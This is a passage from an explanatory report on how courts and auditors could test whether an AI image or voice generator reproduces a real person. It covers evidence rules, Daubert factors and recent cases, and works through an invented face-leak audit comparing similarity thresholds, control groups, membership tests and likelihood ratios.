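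The committee met again in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026). Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that she didn't believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Rule 707's fate remains uncertain. Bellin's abstract says that the rule didn't survive public comment, which goes further than the committee's May decision to keep studying it. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project.

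The panel was relevant to another draft, Rule 901(c), on evidence that may be fake. A party who called a recording a deepfake would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee hasn't approved this draft either, partly because few such disputes have reached judges. In a survey with 931 responses from federal judges, only 15 reported a deepfake challenge, although that number excludes fakes that nobody noticed.

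Rule 901(c) would rarely help someone whose face or voice has leaked. As Brinsa notes, the rule wouldn't apply when a party offers a deepfake to prove that it is fake. Most leakage disputes are about whether the output reproduces the claimant, since both sides agree that a machine made it. Evidence of reproduction would have to pass Rule 702 or the state's own test.

### Three tests under the *Daubert* factors

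Courts applying *Daubert* would treat a similarity threshold, a memorization test and a validated likelihood ratio differently, depending on what the expert wanted to prove with each.

Anyone can test a similarity threshold, and researchers often have. It works well for deciding whether two good photographs show the same person, but it failed as a measure of leakage when Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested it. A judge who asked only whether scientists had tested the recognizer would miss this failure. Searches for near-copies are also testable, because an expert can compare the output with the training image. Membership inference is harder to test on a commercial generator, because outsiders lack the comparison models. Validation studies test LR methods, but a study for a generated voice would have to include outputs from the same generator.

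Courts would exclude few of these methods for lack of peer review, because the published literature on face and speaker recognition, membership inference and likelihood ratios is large. The judge would still need to ask whether any of it covers the use in dispute, since a paper showing that ArcFace recognizes celebrities in photographs doesn't test how well it detects leaked faces.

All three methods can produce an error rate, though not always a relevant one. For a similarity threshold, the relevant rate is again the rate for the whole search. For membership inference, it is the false-positive rate for people similar to the claimant. A near-copy of a detailed portrait is much stronger evidence, because chance would hardly ever produce one. For an LR, the court in *Gissantaner* accepted as an error rate the share of known non-contributors for whom the program's LR wrongly supported inclusion.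 An expert should also show how often misleading LRs were large.

Likelihood-ratio (LR) methods have the most developed standards. Forensic scientists have a published guideline for validating them and a consensus statement on voice comparison, though laboratories can still choose lenient pass marks. No comparable standard sets the threshold at which a generated face counts as a leak, or how many prompts an auditor must try before reporting that a model hasn't memorized somebody, so two experts could follow equally sensible procedures and reach opposite conclusions.

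General acceptance varies by field. Biometrics researchers accept thresholds for comparing real people, but their recent work undermines the inference that a match shows a leak of training data. Machine learning researchers accept extraction of a training image as proof that the model learned from it, but Zhang and colleagues reject membership inference as proof in an individual case. Many forensic scientists accept likelihood ratios, more firmly in Europe and Australasia than in the United States. No field has yet had time to accept a likelihood ratio for the claim that a generator learned from a particular person. After *Kelly*, a California judge should also be wary if the only person vouching for a method works for the company that sells it.

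### What courts have decided about generated faces and voices

No court appears to have ruled on whether a similarity score, a memorization test or a likelihood ratio is good enough evidence that a generated face or voice reproduces a real person. The Tokyo court dismissed Tsuda's claim without finding that the narrator was a clone, and *Greene v. Google* has only passed an early challenge to the complaint.

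In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors allege that a company hired them through the freelance site Fiverr under false pretenses, then sold AI clones of their voices. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York let several of their claims proceed. If the records show who ordered the recordings and what the company did with them, the actors may not need a voice comparison to prove that the clones were made from their recordings.

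The closest ruling on memorization concerns text. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in nine German song lyrics, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court compared the outputs with the original lyrics and found the texts too long and complex to match by chance. A court could apply the same reasoning to a generated picture that copied the background, lighting and pose of one photograph, but not to a new picture of the same face, because that picture could realistically show a look-alike.

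A judge's decision to admit one of these tests would not certify it as an accurate measurement. Under Rule 702, the party offering the testimony need only show that it more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, and the Supreme Court in *Daubert* expected cross-examination and opposing experts to deal with "shaky but admissible evidence". PCAST's demand for black-box studies was stricter than what many courts require. An auditor also has a different job from a judge. A membership score that no court would admit can still give a developer good reason to search its training data. To tell users that its model doesn't leak faces, however, a developer needs much better evidence than results from a method that some court once admitted.

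## How do the three kinds of test compare on the same case?

In an invented audit, a face generator produces 1,000 faces, and an auditor compares each one with a photograph of each of 10,000 people in the training data. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, about 10 of these 10 million comparisons should match by chance. The auditor finds 25 matches, each between a different output and a different person, including the nurse whose portrait came from a hospital website. The auditor then compares the same 1,000 faces with 10,000 similar people who weren't in the training data and finds 11 matches.

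### Counting the matches

A threshold count gives 25 leaks. A more careful auditor will subtract the 10 matches expected by chance and report 15. The chance of getting 25 or more matches when 10 are expected is about one in 21,000, which looks like overwhelming evidence that some faces leaked.

But that calculation requires the FMR to be exactly one in a million for these pictures. Auditors often set a threshold using all the pairs among a limited group of people, so the same people appear in many pairs. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, found that thresholds set this way could have an FMR up to 2.87 times the intended rate. An error of that size would produce about 29 coincidental matches here, more than the auditor found.

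### Subtracting the control group

The 11 matches with people outside the training data measure coincidence directly, whatever the true FMR is. The excess is 25 − 11 = 14. If the matches are independent, the standard deviation of each count is roughly its square root, and the 95% range for the excess is:

14 ± 1.96 × √(25 + 11) = 14 ± 11.8, or about 2 to 26

If nothing had leaked, each of the 36 matches would be equally likely to fall in either group. The chance that at least 25 would fall in the training group would then be 1.4%. This is much weaker evidence than a chance of one in 21,000, but it is more believable.

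Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, use a control group to test invented tables of personal data. They hold back some real records before training the generator, then attack the training records and the held-back records in the same way. Their measure of risk is:

R = (r_train − r_control) / (1 − r_control)

Here r_train and r_control are the attack's success rates on training records and control records. If these rates are 90% and 80%, R is 0.5, because the 10-point difference is half of the 20 points between 80% and a perfect score. In the face audit, 2.5% of outputs matched someone in the training data and 1.1% matched someone in the control group, so R is about 1.4%.

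Holding people back at random before training is better than looking for similar people afterwards, because the people held back then differ from those in the training data only by chance. For tabular data, Giomi and colleagues found that holding back a few thousand records didn't make the synthetic data less useful. An outside auditor usually has to look for similar people afterwards, since only the developer can hold anyone back.

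Laboratories that identify proteins use a similar control. They search for matches among real protein sequences and among "decoys", reversed or shuffled sequences that don't occur in nature. *A cross-validation scheme for machine learning algorithms in shotgun proteomics* explains how to estimate the share of false matches by dividing the number of decoy matches by the number of real-sequence matches. In the audit this is 11/25, or 44%. A match picked at random from the 25 therefore has about a 56% chance of being a leak, but we can't tell from the count whether the nurse's match is a leak.

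*False discovery rate estimation using candidate peptides for each spectrum* points out that the decoy method assumes false matches are equally likely in both lists. With faces, this assumption can fail if the control group differs in age, ancestry or picture quality, or if the recognizer learned from the 10,000 training people but not from the control group. Dai and colleagues found that strangers from a recognizer's own training data get very high scores less often than other strangers do. The training group would then probably have fewer coincidental matches, and the subtraction could hide a real leak.

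Real matches also tend to cluster, which makes the range of 2 to 26 too narrow. In Dai and colleagues' search for people who were in both a benchmark and a training collection, 30 training images, many of them corrupted, accounted for 184 of the 510 matches. Overlapping comparisons also make the range too narrow. IJB-C's 6.2 million pairs of people were equivalent to only about 2.7 million independent comparisons. If the audit lost the same proportion of information, the range would be about −4 to 32, which includes no leakage. That range is probably too wide, because the same outputs go through both searches, and an output with a common type of face would add matches to both counts.

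The method for calculating the range matters too. In *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) simulated two equally accurate recognizers and calculated ranges for their error rates in six ways. Three of the six could have led a researcher to conclude that one recognizer was worse. Dai and colleagues recommend resampling people instead of comparisons, but Fogliato and colleagues found that resampling can give ranges that are too narrow when error rates are close to zero, as they are here. They prefer a formula called the Wilson interval, adjusted for people who appear in several comparisons.

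### Testing who was in the data

A membership test could show whether the nurse's portrait was in the training data, but this auditor already knows that it was. An outsider who doesn't know might use a test that detects 44% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. It would flag about 4,400 of the 10,000 people in the training data and 10 of the 10,000 others. That is a good result for a membership test, but only about 14 of the 10,000 people in the training data seem to have appeared in the output.

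The test would also flag about five of the 11 or so training people whose matches were coincidences, because they were in the data. A positive result for the nurse would therefore show that the model could have learned her face, but not that this output shows her. It might be some evidence of a leak, since the test probably detects people more easily if the model has memorized their faces. Giomi and colleagues make the same distinction for tables, where proving that someone's record was in the original data doesn't show which synthetic records are linked to that person.

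Tests that retrain the generator for each person also tend to cover few people. Giomi and colleagues note that researchers usually try one such method on a few hand-picked, unusual records, and that it is unclear how well those results apply to everyone else.

Some membership tests need only the outputs. The survey *Tabular Data Synthesis with Differential Privacy* (2024) describes an attack that counts how many synthetic records lie close to a person's real record. In the face audit, 25 of the 10,000 training people had an output above the threshold, compared with 11 of the 10,000 others. For an outsider who doesn't know whether the nurse was in the data, her match has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 25/11 = 2.3 in favor of membership, with a 95% range of about 1.1 to 4.6. One matching output is weak evidence that a person's photograph was in the training data.

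### Weighing the nurse's case

The same match gives a very different likelihood ratio (LR) if we compare the proposition that this output reproduces the nurse's face with the proposition that the resemblance is a coincidence. Suppose every leaked face would score above the threshold. The probability of a match is then 1 if the output reproduces her face and 11 in 10 million if the resemblance is a coincidence, so the LR is about 909,000.

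That sounds conclusive, but the prior odds are tiny. The control group suggests that about 14 of the 10 million pairs are real leaks. The posterior odds are:

(14 / 10,000,000) × (10,000,000 / 11) = 14/11

This is a probability of 56%, the same as before, because the calculation uses the same counts. An LR becomes more useful when the expert knows something specific to the nurse's case. If the prompt was "a friendly nurse", coincidental matches with real nurses might be ten times as common. The LR would then fall to about 91,000 and, with the same prior odds, the probability to 11%. But the prior odds might also be higher, since that prompt could make the model more likely to reproduce a nurse's portrait. They would be higher still if the portrait appeared 100 times in the training data, because models copy duplicated pictures more often.

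### Using the same score twice

Suppose the auditor tells an expert that the nurse is one of 25 suspected leaks, of which about 14 are real. The expert calculates an LR of 909,000 from her similarity score, and the auditor multiplies it by odds of 14 to 11. The resulting odds that the output shows her are more than a million to one.

This counts the score twice, because the score had already raised the odds from 14 in 10 million to 14:11 when it put her on the list. The same calculation would make each of the 25 matches almost certain, although about 11 of them are probably coincidences.

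Forensic scientists have argued about a similar problem with DNA databases. Pawitan (2021), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, compares it to a card trick. A match is impressive if the magician sets the card aside before you name it, but not if the magician searches the deck for the card you named. In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended dividing the LR by the size of the database when police find a suspect by searching it. Most Bayesian statisticians replied that the search doesn't weaken the evidence against the person it finds, but slightly strengthens it by ruling out everyone else in the database.

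Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different propositions. The committee's LR is for whether somebody in the database left the DNA, while the Bayesian LR is for whether the particular person who matched did. Suppose there are 10,000 people in the database, the match has an LR of one million, and the odds are even that the source is in the database. The committee's method multiplies the even odds by 1,000,000/10,000, which gives 100 to 1. The Bayesian method starts with prior odds of about 1 to 20,000 for the person who matched and multiplies them by an LR of two million, which also gives 100 to 1.

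Pawitan proposes a third method, which multiplies the full LR by the prior odds that the source is in the database. In this example the result is a million to one. Pawitan treats the prior as a likelihood, not a probability. Anyone who reads the result as ordinary odds will overstate the case 10,000-fold, because they will count the match twice, first to get from "somebody in the database" to "this person" and again in the LR.

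Among scores that pass the threshold, a higher one can still provide a little more information. To use it, the auditor would need to know how often real leaks and coincidences that pass the threshold score that high. In Dai and colleagues' search, a single reviewer checked the sample of matches. Of those clear enough to judge, the reviewer confirmed 50% in the range just above the cutoff and between 69% and 78% in each higher range. Each range contained only 7 to 13 such matches, but there was little sign that a match scoring 0.9 was more likely to be confirmed than one scoring 0.6.

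### Second opinions

The auditor might run a second recognizer, also with an FMR of one in a million, and find that it matches the nurse too. But recognizers are trained on similar photographs with similar methods, so both may falsely match someone who looks very much like the nurse. The chance that both falsely match the same pair would be one in a trillion only if their errors were independent.

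Different recognizers can make the same errors. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) picked, for each of four commercial recognizers, the three highest-scoring pairs of strangers with scores between the thresholds for FMRs of one in 100,000 and one in a million. Three pairs appeared on the lists of two recognizers. With about nine million comparisons, this would almost never happen if the errors were independent. Geradts found that recognizers also share errors across groups of people. Of 18 ancestry groups, 15 deviated from the average in the same direction with all seven recognizers that had complete results. Calculations that ignore shared errors can be misleading. *Serial fusion of multi-modal biometric systems* (2024) assumed that recognizers decide independently, and its predictions were less reliable when the recognizers' scores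 were correlated.

The control matches show how much evidence a second recognizer adds. Suppose it confirms 18 of the 25 training matches and 4 of the 11 control matches. The estimated share of coincidences falls from 44% to 4/18, or 22%, so the probability that the nurse's match is a leak rises from 56% to 78%. This helps, but it multiplies the odds of a leak by only 2.75, not by a million. With just 11 control matches, this figure is rough.

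Human reviewers have a similar problem, because the false matches that pass a strict threshold are the most convincing look-alikes. Edakoth and colleagues showed pairs of faces to 801 untrained people without telling them what the recognizer had decided. The reviewers accepted fewer than 10% of the false matches from loose thresholds but 21% of those from the strictest range. They also recognized only 67% of the same-person pairs. At those rates, one reviewer's judgment of "same person" has an LR of 0.67/0.21 = 3.2, which would raise the nurse's probability from 56% to 80%. Trained examiners would probably do better, and the researchers had deliberately chosen hard pairs. But the rate at which reviewers accepted false matches in the strictest range varied nearly twofold depending on which recognizer had picked the pairs, so an audit would need to measure this rate for its own recognizer.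 The auditor also can't multiply 2.75 by 3.2, since the same look-alike may fool both the second recognizer and the reviewer.

Details that the search did not use would be better evidence. Face recognizers, for example, crop out most of the background, so if the output also reproduces the hospital corridor behind the nurse, with the same poster on the wall, a look-alike is no longer a plausible explanation.

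### The approaches side by side

| | Threshold count | Count with a control group | Membership test | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question answered** | How many outputs score above a threshold? | How many more matches are there than with similar people outside the data? | Was this person or photograph in the training data? | How strongly does the evidence favor one stated explanation over another? |
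| **Data and access needed** | Outputs, training photographs and a recognizer | The same, plus photographs of similar people known to be outside the data | The person's photograph, and usually access to the model and comparable models | Scores from cases of known origin that resemble the disputed one |
| **Control of false alarms** | The FMR and the number of comparisons, if the FMR is right | The control count, if coincidences are equally likely in both groups | The false-positive rate for similar non-members | Calibration on cases of known origin, and a realistic prior |
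| **One person or a whole model** | Whole model | Whole model | One person or photograph | One person |
| **Main weakness** | Counts look-alikes as leaks | Doesn't show which matches are leaks | Doesn't show whose face came out | Depends heavily on the propositions and the relevant population |
| **Result in the invented audit** | 25 leaks | About 14 leaks, with a range of 2 to 26 | About 4,400 of the 10,000 training people flagged | An LR of 909,000 for the nurse, but a probability of 56% |

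### What an evaluation report should state

- **The claim.** Say whether it concerns resemblance, derivation or copying. For an LR, give both propositions, the relevant population and the prior odds used in any final probability.
- **The search.** Give the prompts and the numbers of outputs, people and photographs, and explain how the auditor chose the photographs.
- **Missing faces.** Say how many images the software couldn't process. With its default settings, a commercial system that Geradts tested found no face in 22% of images, mostly the small faces in security-camera pictures.
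- **The recognizer.** Name it and its training data, and say whether it learned from anyone in the audit. Describe the cropping too, because a threshold set with one crop may not work with another.
- **The threshold.** Give the intended FMR and the number of people and independent pairs used to measure it.
- **The counts.** Report matches for both the training group and the control group, how the auditor chose the control group, and a range that allows for people who appear in several matches.
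- **Individual cases.** Say how each one came to the auditor's attention and which evidence played no part in selecting it.
- **Human review.** Give every answer, including "inconclusive", for the control matches as well as the suspected leaks.
- **Missed leaks.** Say how many planted leaks the whole procedure found, especially if the report concludes that nobody's face leaked.
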